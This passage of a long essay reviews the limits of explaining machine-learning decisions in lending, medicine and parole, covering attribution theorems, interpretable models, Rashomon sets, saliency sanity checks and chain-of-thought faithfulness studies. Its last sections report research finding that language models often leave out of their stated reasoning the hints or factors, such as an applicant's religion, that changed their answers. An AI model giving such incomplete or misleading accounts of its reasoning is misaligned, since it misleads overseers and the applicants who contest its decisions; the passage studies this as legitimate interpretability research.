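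A negative number also does not show which way to change a feature. With the coin-toss baseline, a person with neither feature gets −0.25 for each feature, just like the person with both. Yet the person with neither would raise the output by gaining a feature, while the person with both would raise it by losing one.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, a measure of how well the treatment worked. That conclusion may be correct, but the Shapley values do not establish it.

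### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond one small network. Their theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of the output along a path from a baseline to the case.

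A complete attribution may not show how a small change would affect the applicant's score, because it depends on how the model scores people very different from the applicant. Suppose a score depends only on how many credit cards a person has. The applicant has five, and the baseline person has none. One model adds 0.2 for every card. A second adds 0.3 for each of the first four and subtracts 0.2 for each further card. Both models give the applicant a score of 1 and the baseline person a score of 0, so a complete method has to attribute the difference of 1 to the cards in both. But cancelling a card would lower the applicant's score to 0.8 in the first model and raise it to 1.2 in the second.

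In the general theorem, a user looks only at the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to changes in a feature near its current value, such as rising or falling. A decision rule has a guaranteed success rate for rising models and another for falling models. The theorem shows that these two rates can add up to at most 100%, which the user could also achieve by flipping a coin. It requires three conditions:

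- The feature can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it.

Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition. Linear models do not, and for them attributions do identify the effect of each feature.

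The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a class, so it does not prove that SHAP fails on most networks used in practice. Ordinary training might favour models that behave similarly near the applicant and far away. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore analysed a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient. For the baselines they considered, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also tested trained networks, and the results for SHAP were similarly discouraging.

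Their remedy is to define the task precisely and query the model directly. For the person with both features in the two-feature network, running the model once without each feature shows that removing either one flips the output. With continuous features, the computer can sample many values in the relevant range if there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change between samples. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect with a probability above 90% and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method suits narrow questions better than a general search for features that might matter.

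People who contest decisions often ask narrow questions, such as whether a postcode changed the result. Applicants usually cannot run the model themselves to check this, so they need either access to it or an independent body to run the test for them.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to other kinds of explanation. It starts with all the models that a person considers possible and keeps those that match the known prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows the remaining models' possible outputs on a random sample of other cases. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep tree can isolate each sampled case in its own tiny branch and produce any outputs there without changing the SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative once the person knows a limit on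 the tree's depth. A lender could therefore make the same attribution more useful by also disclosing the limit on its model's complexity.

Guarantees can make an explanation informative even without a limit on the model's complexity. A rule such as "income below 20,000 and debts above 5,000 lead to refusal" is informative about arbitrarily deep trees if it holds without exception, but not if it holds only 95% of the time. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation is informative if the lender guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the result, because every closer case must have the same output. Barceló and colleagues found these kinds of guarantee hard to compute for networks. Approximate versions take less computation, but they provide no certainty about other cases unless the model's complexity is limited.

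This standard is stricter than some applicants need. A counterfactual without the guarantee counts as uninformative because it reveals nothing about a random sample of other people. But it can still show one applicant exactly what would have led to approval, and that applicant may only want to know how to get the loan.

### Explanations that reproduce the whole model

The explanations so far leave out most of the model. One way to ensure that nothing important is missing would be to find a simpler model that always gives the same output. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function. Its complexity gap theorem proves that if an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. This follows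 almost directly from the definition, because if the two always agreed, the explanation's program would also compute the model, contradicting the assumption that the model's shortest program is longer.

The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, and a rule list that got one case in a million wrong would be almost perfect. The theorem also does not imply that a model with many parameters has high complexity. A huge network may compute something that a short program could compute, as the two-feature network does on a small scale, and no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity to find out. Rao also argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations understandable to people, and negligible error. The complexity gap theorem cannot support that conclusion alone, since a single error may well be negligible.

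Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They consider models that give probabilities for their outputs, as language models do. In their definition, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate those probabilities to any desired precision. Apart from logarithmic and constant terms, their inequality is:

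expected log perplexity + expected length of the explanation ≥ expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the output

Log perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the true output, so it is low when the model gives that output a high probability. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the true output from the input. All three quantities are in bits, and the averages are over the inputs and outputs that occur in practice.

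A coding argument makes the inequality plausible. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to compress the true output, giving short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones. The code for an output then has roughly as many bits as its log perplexity. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the output, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program. If the shortest program takes 1,000 bits and the log perplexity is 300 bits, the explanation needs about 700 bits, or 100 characters at seven bits each.

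Suzuki and Wang conclude that in a complex environment, a model that performs well cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and understandable. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing AI governance on the premise that explanations will always be incomplete.

For high-stakes decisions, that conclusion is stronger than the inequality supports. A parole decision is either yes or no, and a program that prints "no" is very short. The complexity of the output is therefore at most a small constant, however complicated the prisoner's life or the model may be, so the inequality puts almost no lower limit on the length of the explanation. The statement "the model refuses parole in this case with probability 1" would be completely faithful under the definition because it reproduces the model's behaviour for that prisoner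 exactly, but it gives no reason for the refusal.

Longer outputs raise the limit, but a program can always store the output and print it, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. For a 300-word answer from a language model, it could not rule out an explanation of about the same length. An explanation that people would find useful might have to be far longer, but the inequality does not prove this. Suzuki and Wang note that the output can be defined to include the network's internal values. That would raise the limit considerably, but few people who contest a decision want an account of every internal value.

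The coding argument is stronger for a rule that covers many decisions. Suppose a lender publishes a rule from which anyone can calculate its model's probabilities for a million applicants. The rule, together with the codes for the million true outcomes, must be about as long as the shortest program that derives those outcomes from the applications. If repayment follows intricate but predictable patterns, a model that predicts it well cannot have a short rule. This is an obstacle to publishing a complex model's complete rules, rather than to explaining one person's refusal.

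The inequality does not apply to partial explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on them to future work. A partial explanation can still be accurate. "A missed payment and no home always lead to refusal" leaves out most of the scorecard, but it is true of every applicant it covers. The same kind of statement can be true of a network, although finding and verifying it may take far more computation, and it may involve too many features for the applicant to use.

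## Comparisons on real data: simple models against complex ones

If a model that people can read performs as well as a neural network, an institution can use it and avoid the difficulties of explaining the network. Researchers check this by training simple and complex models on the same past cases and comparing their errors on test data.

### The dispute over a trade-off

Many researchers expect readable models to be less accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes a trade-off in which accurate models such as neural networks and boosted trees usually can't be understood, while readable ones such as logistic regression and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate. Boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into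 a probability.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as tables that record age or number of arrests. On such data, she writes, simple and complex models often show no significant difference in performance once the features are well prepared. She also criticises a well-known graph of the trade-off, published by the U.S. defence research agency DARPA, which had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

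Rudin adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset understate the value of a readable model. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But reading the models helped the researchers find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful features.

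Simple models can also look worse than they are because of how programs build them. A standard algorithm for growing decision trees picks one question at a time and may use 200 conditions where five would do. Newer methods search for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the price of each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the model gains a rule only when that rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The search can take very long in the worst case, so people who choose a readable model do much of the hard computation during training instead of afterwards, when someone asks for an explanation. Rudin reports that one program found the best rule list for a Florida dataset on reoffending in under a minute, and that its three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. That is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence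 about complex models, since COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She has not yet encountered a high-stakes task that needed a completely opaque model, though she accepts that one might exist.

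Neither side disputes that the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models is often small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. People who think proven reliability is enough to accept a model may still object to losing even a little accuracy.

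### The pneumonia model that learned the wrong lesson

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Neural networks were the most accurate, but on one dataset they beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers also trained a less accurate rule-learning program, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

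The rule described a real pattern. Doctors saw asthmatics with pneumonia as high-risk, so they often admitted them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, they died less often than other patients. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide which patients could safely be treated as outpatients, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract. A hospital that followed the rule might have withheld the treatment that kept asthmatics alive.

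The network was trained on the same data, so it had probably learned the same pattern, as Caruana (2017) points out. The researchers could have corrected how it handled asthma, but they did not know what other harmful patterns it contained that the rule learner had missed. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients.

Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthmatics among them also received intensive care, so predicting a low risk for them would have counted as correct. Removing the pattern might have lowered the test score while making the model safer. This is a serious objection to the view that reliability is enough, because the tests measured how well the model predicted deaths under the old treatment policy, and the hospital planned to use the model to change that policy.

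Caruana later returned to pneumonia with generalized additive models, which extend the points score by replacing each fixed number of points with a curve:

score = starting value + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

Each curve depends on one feature, so a doctor can see from the age curve how the score changes at every age. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that such a model also associated chest pain and heart disease with a lower risk. Sudden jumps at round-numbered ages almost always came from human habits or policies. Caruana considers the original model suitable for an insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under existing care, but says it needs repair before a hospital can use it to choose treatments.

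Being able to read the rules helped here because the pattern looked wrong to people who knew medicine. They might have accepted a false pattern that sounded plausible. An auditor could also have found this one by changing only the asthma entry, but would have had to suspect it first. Reading the rules let the researchers notice a mistake they had not thought to look for.

### A parole tool in Catalonia

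Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions about parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested whether a more complex model would do better, as an outside audit had recommended.

Singh and Castillo first needed reliable outcomes. A return to prison doesn't always mean a new crime, because courts sometimes sentence people for something they did before their first term. They turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program and revised it with experts from the justice department until its labels matched the experts' labels. This gave them 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained on. Each record had 43 features, including 20 that are fixed, such as age at the time of the crime,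 and 23 that can change, such as drug abuse or a lack of financial resources.

They compared RisCanvi with boosted trees and with a points score that used whole-number weights. They coded every feature so that a higher value meant more risk, and allowed no negative weights in the points score, so overcoming an addiction could never raise a prisoner's score. They applied the same restriction to the boosted trees.

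The test covered 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended within five years:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as now used | 55.3% | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| Boosted trees | 70.7% | 12.1% | 46.6% |
| Whole-number points score | 70.0% | 17.0% | 43.0% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of reoffenders a model identifies and the share of non-reoffenders it clears. It is more informative here than ordinary accuracy because a model that cleared everyone would be right 71% of the time without identifying any reoffenders. That model's balanced accuracy would be 50%, not far below RisCanvi's.

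The important comparison is between the boosted trees and the points score, which differ by only 0.7 percentage points. RisCanvi's poor result is not evidence against simple models, because RisCanvi is a logistic regression. The new models had far more data, and Singh and Castillo trained the points score specifically for balanced accuracy.

A tool with better balanced accuracy can still be worse for some people. Among the people released in 2019, RisCanvi missed about 460 reoffenders and wrongly flagged about 70 others, while the points score missed about 90 and wrongly flagged about 570. A prisoner who would not reoffend therefore has good reason to prefer RisCanvi, despite its worse balanced accuracy. Whether or not anyone can understand the model, the choice between the tools depends on how a society weighs crimes it fails to prevent against people it detains needlessly.

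The study covers one tool in one region and includes no neural network. The comparison also starts after much of the difficult work is done, because several of the 43 features, such as "hostility" and "absence of viable future plans", are already judgements that reduce complicated information about a person to one entry. A simple formula can combine these judgements, but it could not have made them from interviews and case files.

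### When equally good models give different reasons

Singh and Castillo found many points scores that were almost equally accurate. Researchers call the set of all such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Breiman brought the idea into statistics in 2001. In the usual definition, a model of a given kind belongs to the set if

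its error ≤ the lowest error of any model of that kind + ε

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Predictive multiplicity means that models in the set give different outputs for the same person.

Singh and Castillo ran ten searches for points scores within one percentage point of the best they had found, because computing the whole set of such scores is usually impossible. They kept the 78 models with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. On average, two of these models classified 91% of people the same way, and all 78 did so for nearly 70%. Most of the differences were for people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

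Models with similar accuracy don't necessarily agree this often. If each of 78 models misclassified about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the points score in the test, and the errors were spread evenly across people, about 27 models would be wrong about each person and 51 would be right. Then 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 possible pairs of models would disagree, and average agreement would be only 54%. The real models agreed more because they made many of the same mistakes. If one model wrongly flagged a prisoner, another probably would have too, so agreement among the models does not show that they are right.

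Although the models mostly agreed on the outcome, their weights varied widely. Suppose that lack of money and lack of family support nearly always occur together. Score A gives 4 points for lack of money and none for lack of support, score B does the reverse, and both flag anyone with 4 points. The two scores then flag almost the same people and are almost equally accurate. Both flag a prisoner who has both problems, but score A does so because he lacks money and score B because he lacks family support. If he then finds a well-paid job, only score B still flags him.

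Both explanations are completely faithful to their models. But the data do not support one model over the other, so we can't treat either explanation as the reason this prisoner is dangerous. With a readable score, he can see which rule the institution applied, check the arithmetic and correct a false entry. He can't tell from the score whether the rule's weights measure the causes of crime, or whether another reasonable rule would have treated him the same way.

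Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that conflicts between equally accurate models can weaken the justification for a decision. If one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it, the applicant may ask why the lender used the first. The lender could reply that institutions must often choose one of several reasonable rules, as a government does when it sets a speed limit. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a risk score, unlike a speed limit, is supposed to describe the person it concerns.

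Opaque models have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Changing the random starting weights can produce a different network with similar accuracy. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, reports that models in the same Rashomon set often give conflicting feature attributions. Advice based on one model also often fails for another, so an applicant who does everything a lender recommends may be refused again after the lender updates its model.

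Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In the test, this policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for the single points score. It missed 31.1% of reoffenders, compared with 17.0%, and its balanced accuracy was 70.6%. The policy works like an automatic appeal, because prisoners don't have to find a more favourable model themselves. It also judges different people by different models, although each result still comes from one model that people can read.

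Haghighat and colleagues instead edit the models' predictions until they largely agree. One of their methods finds the two models that disagree most, checks which does worse on cases with known outcomes where they differ, and corrects that one. An institution can then train a single interpretable model to copy the agreed predictions. Agreement makes decisions depend less on an arbitrary choice of model, but several interpretable models might copy the same predictions equally well, so the reasons given for a decision can still depend on an arbitrary choice among them.

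### What larger comparisons show

Predictive multiplicity also helps explain why simple models can do well. When an outcome depends partly on chance or unrecorded events, many different models may be about equally accurate, and some of them may be simple enough to understand. Finding out how often this happens requires broader comparisons.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in 68,500 runs, which covered many settings for each model. An institution therefore does not always have to give up accuracy for a readable model, but the study does not show that a readable model will match the best opaque one on every dataset.

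A much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It does not compare them with opaque models, so it cannot settle the dispute about those, but it shows that the choice of interpretable method matters. On tasks that predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines, a modern form of additive model, did best, and ordinary linear models were among the worst. A study that uses only linear regression to represent readable models can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

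On yes-or-no tasks, which resemble many decisions about credit and parole, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of methods. Explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, one old method did poorly, and the others' results overlapped. Measurable properties of a dataset, such as its size, did not reliably predict which method would do best. Compact models could also be slow to find. One program that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the standard method.

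Simple models sometimes lose by a wide margin. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested several models on seven datasets. Their measure, macro F1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, gives every category equal weight, and has a maximum of 1. Five of the results were:

| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
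| Income level | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Rating of a car | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

On credit risk, logistic regression nearly matched the boosted trees. Logistic regression did very badly on the last three tasks, but on two of them a decision tree closed most of the gap. This suggests that a weighted sum was a poor fit for those two tasks, as it was for the two-feature network. On gestures, both simple models were far behind. The last three tasks also have more than two possible answers, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that this can make even a fairly simple additive model hard to read. Each feature may need a separate curve for every answer, and an answer's probability may not rise when its curve does, because the other curves may rise faster.

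Elhadri and colleagues offer their own network as a readable alternative that loses little accuracy. The network describes its internal features with short rules and adds the features up. But a typical prediction for the forest data uses 115 of these features, and the rules do not cover every case in which a feature is active, so most people would find it hard to dispute such a prediction.

Opaque models for tables have also improved. Tabular foundation models are large networks that learn from millions of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last step of one such network so that each prediction became a weighted average of the known outcomes of past cases. With this change, a lender could show an applicant which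 earlier borrowers influenced the result.

The change barely affected accuracy on 55 datasets (82.87%, compared with 82.91% for a similar network with an opaque last step). But the weights were spread as widely as if the model had used 29% of all past cases equally, or 2,900 borrowers in a file of 10,000. Limiting it to five cases made a prediction much easier to inspect but lowered accuracy to 81.28%. The network still determined which borrowers counted as similar, and nobody could follow how.

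On tabular data, the accuracy lost by using a readable model ranges from almost none to a large amount, and an institution can't tell from a benchmark average how much it would lose on its own task. This makes Rudin's weaker proposal attractive. If a lender had to publish the accuracy of both its opaque model and a well-built readable one, applicants and regulators could judge whether the difference justified the opacity.

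### Why these results do not extend to images, speech and free text

Each column in a table means the same thing in every row, so a model can give a column such as missed payments a weight that people understand. Simple models work largely because someone has already decided what to record and how to measure it.

A single pixel has no fixed meaning. If a patient lies slightly further to the left during a scan, the same tumour affects different pixels. A points score would need a weight for the brightness at each position, but that brightness is almost useless for detecting cancer unless the model also considers the surrounding pixels. An image with a million pixels has about 500 billion pairs of pixels, and a recognisable shape usually involves far more than two pixels. Sound recordings have the same problem because a word can begin at any moment.

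The meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words as well as the words themselves. "The drug caused the rash, not the infection" and "The infection caused the rash, not the drug" contain the same words but describe cases that need different treatment. A model that adds up a fixed number of points for each word would give both sentences the same score.

Deep networks handle images, audio and text well because their layers learn useful combinations of pixels, sounds or words. Elhadri and colleagues note that deep networks made major advances in computer vision but remained behind boosted trees on tabular data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she argues that designers can still build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy.

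A model can learn misleading patterns from medical images, much as one did from the pneumonia records. Rudin describes a network that analyzed chest X-rays and relied partly on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and identified the type of X-ray machine. The pneumonia researchers could read the suspicious rule about asthma, but the X-ray network had no readable rule showing its reliance on "portable".

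A hospital could ask radiologists to describe each image, and then calculate a points score from their descriptions. Catalan prison staff do something similar when they answer RisCanvi's questions about a prisoner. The calculation is easy to follow, but it depends on human judgements that may be hard to explain, and it misses whatever the descriptions leave out. If a neural network writes the descriptions instead, it is hard to explain how it arrived at them.

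A bank that decides on loans using a short form may therefore have little need for an opaque model. An agency that wants software to read letters, medical notes or appeals has fewer alternatives to one. So does anyone who wants to build AI that debates with people, because it has to understand objections in ordinary language, which a points score cannot do.

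## Tests of whether explanations match the computation

Hospitals that read scans with a deep network, or agencies that read letters with a language model, have to explain the output after the fact. Nobody has the correct explanation to compare with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the model or its input in a way that a faithful explanation must reflect, then check whether the explanation changes too. If it doesn't, it is wrong about whatever they changed.

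### Heat maps that outlast the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Such maps are easy to believe because a map for a photograph of a bird usually marks the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the network in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. Once every layer had been randomized, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that still looked the same could not reflect that learning.

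Plain gradient maps, which show how sharply the output responds to each pixel, changed a great deal when the researchers scrambled the model's layers, and so did maps from a popular method called GradCAM. But maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same no matter how many layers they scrambled. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

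In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise the wrong answers. If heat maps for CT scans stayed the same after a network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses. The Guided Backpropagation maps did change this time, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer might have noticed nothing wrong.

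With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several layers, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the output, soon bore no relation to the original ones. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline. If the picture is a white digit on black and the baseline is black, every background pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so the digit stands out even when the network has learned nothing about digits.

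The result of the test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version because its maps marked the object that determined the label and differed visibly from its maps for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a map of what matters can look similar to a map of the edges.

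Researchers still use the test on newer networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a network designed to be easier to interpret, found that scrambling the weights changed the maps considerably, and concluded that the maps show what the model really sees. The test can't establish this, because a method that computed perfect attributions and then reversed every sign would also produce different maps for a scrambled network. That method would pass the test even though its attribution for every pixel was wrong.

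### When two methods explain one output differently

A lender can choose among many attribution methods, which may give an applicant different reasons for the same refusal. Krishna, Han and colleagues (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022) applied six common methods to the same predictions and compared the top features, their order and their signs. A data scientist they interviewed had seen a bankruptcy count towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another.

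Such conflicts were common. For a neural network trained on seven features of defendants scored by COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In 86% of their responses to conflicting explanations, data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

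Some of these conflicts arise because the methods answer different questions. Suppose a risk score is

3 × missed payments + 1 × debt in thousands

and an applicant has one missed payment and a debt of 10,000. The gradient is 3 for missed payments and 1 for debt, so missed payments come first. A method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives 3 to missed payments and 10 to debt, so debt comes first. Both are correct. One more missed payment would raise the score by more than another thousand of debt, but the existing debt contributed more points. The methods that Krishna and colleagues compared on tabular data divided along this line. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, while gradient-times-input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and the two groups disagreed with each other.

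*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* gives a more extreme example, a model trained on 20 random features that had nothing to do with the outcome. The model memorised accidental patterns. SHAP rated the features as important because the model used them. Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values worsens predictions for new cases, rated them as irrelevant because none of them improved those predictions. A person refused a loan by such a model would need the SHAP ratings, since the useless features did affect the decision.

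A lender should therefore state which question its explanation answers. This would not resolve every conflict between methods, because two methods can also approximate a complex network badly in different ways. Krishna and colleagues found disagreement at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Agreement between methods does not prove that they are faithful to the model either, since Bilodeau's theorem applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

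Later studies kept the attribution method fixed and changed the model. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed in only one source of chance, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. They compared the attributions for pairs of equally good networks that gave the same answer for the same case, using four methods. On tabular data, different starting weights generally led to the least agreement about the top features. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, found significant disagreement about driving scenes among 100 tree-based models whose performance differed by no more than 2%, and also among 32 neural networks.

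Explanations of two equally accurate networks may differ even though each is faithful to its own network, as with equally accurate points scores. Comparing the two explanations therefore can't show whether either one is faithful.

### The hint test for language models

A language model can explain itself in words. Its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, looks like a record of how it reached a decision. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, note the answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed the answer, and the researchers look for any mention of it in the chain of thought. They then calculate

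faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they planted cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other language models.

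Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

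The definition matters a great deal. Young had a language model judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and also used a second procedure that accepted any telltale phrase and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
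| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A model might write that a professor favours C, add that it will work through the question itself, and then argue for C. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge might reasonably decide that the text obscures how much the advice mattered. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the set of hints and the judge, so rates from different studies may not be comparable.

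An applicant who receives only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint than one who also sees the chain of thought. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short final answer naturally leaves out much of the reasoning.

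### Unmentioned factors in loans and hiring

Planted hints, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, rarely appear in real loan files. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven language models. One language model generated factors that might matter, and another rewrote each application in two versions that differed in a single factor. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and it was cited in the reasoning for no more than 30% of the pairs in which the two versions received different decisions.

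Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When the two versions of an application led to different decisions, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. In hiring, several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black people, usually by three to five percentage points, without citing gender or race.

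Each version received only one response, so a single pair could differ by chance. The evidence that religion had an effect comes from the pattern across 2,500 applications. But an applicant who read the refusal would have spent the appeal disputing the debt ratio and would have seen no reason in the text to check for religion.

These findings also show why a good result on the hint test does not make a model's explanations trustworthy in general. A model could acknowledge every professor's opinion and still never mention religion. Researchers can test only the factors they think of, which is why this study used a language model to suggest factors.

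### Omitted reasons and false reasons

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes that reasoning text is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test does not distinguish a false account from an incomplete one. Every chain of thought leaves something out, because a network's computation involves far more than a paragraph can describe. The stated reasons may have affected the answer even if the hint did too.

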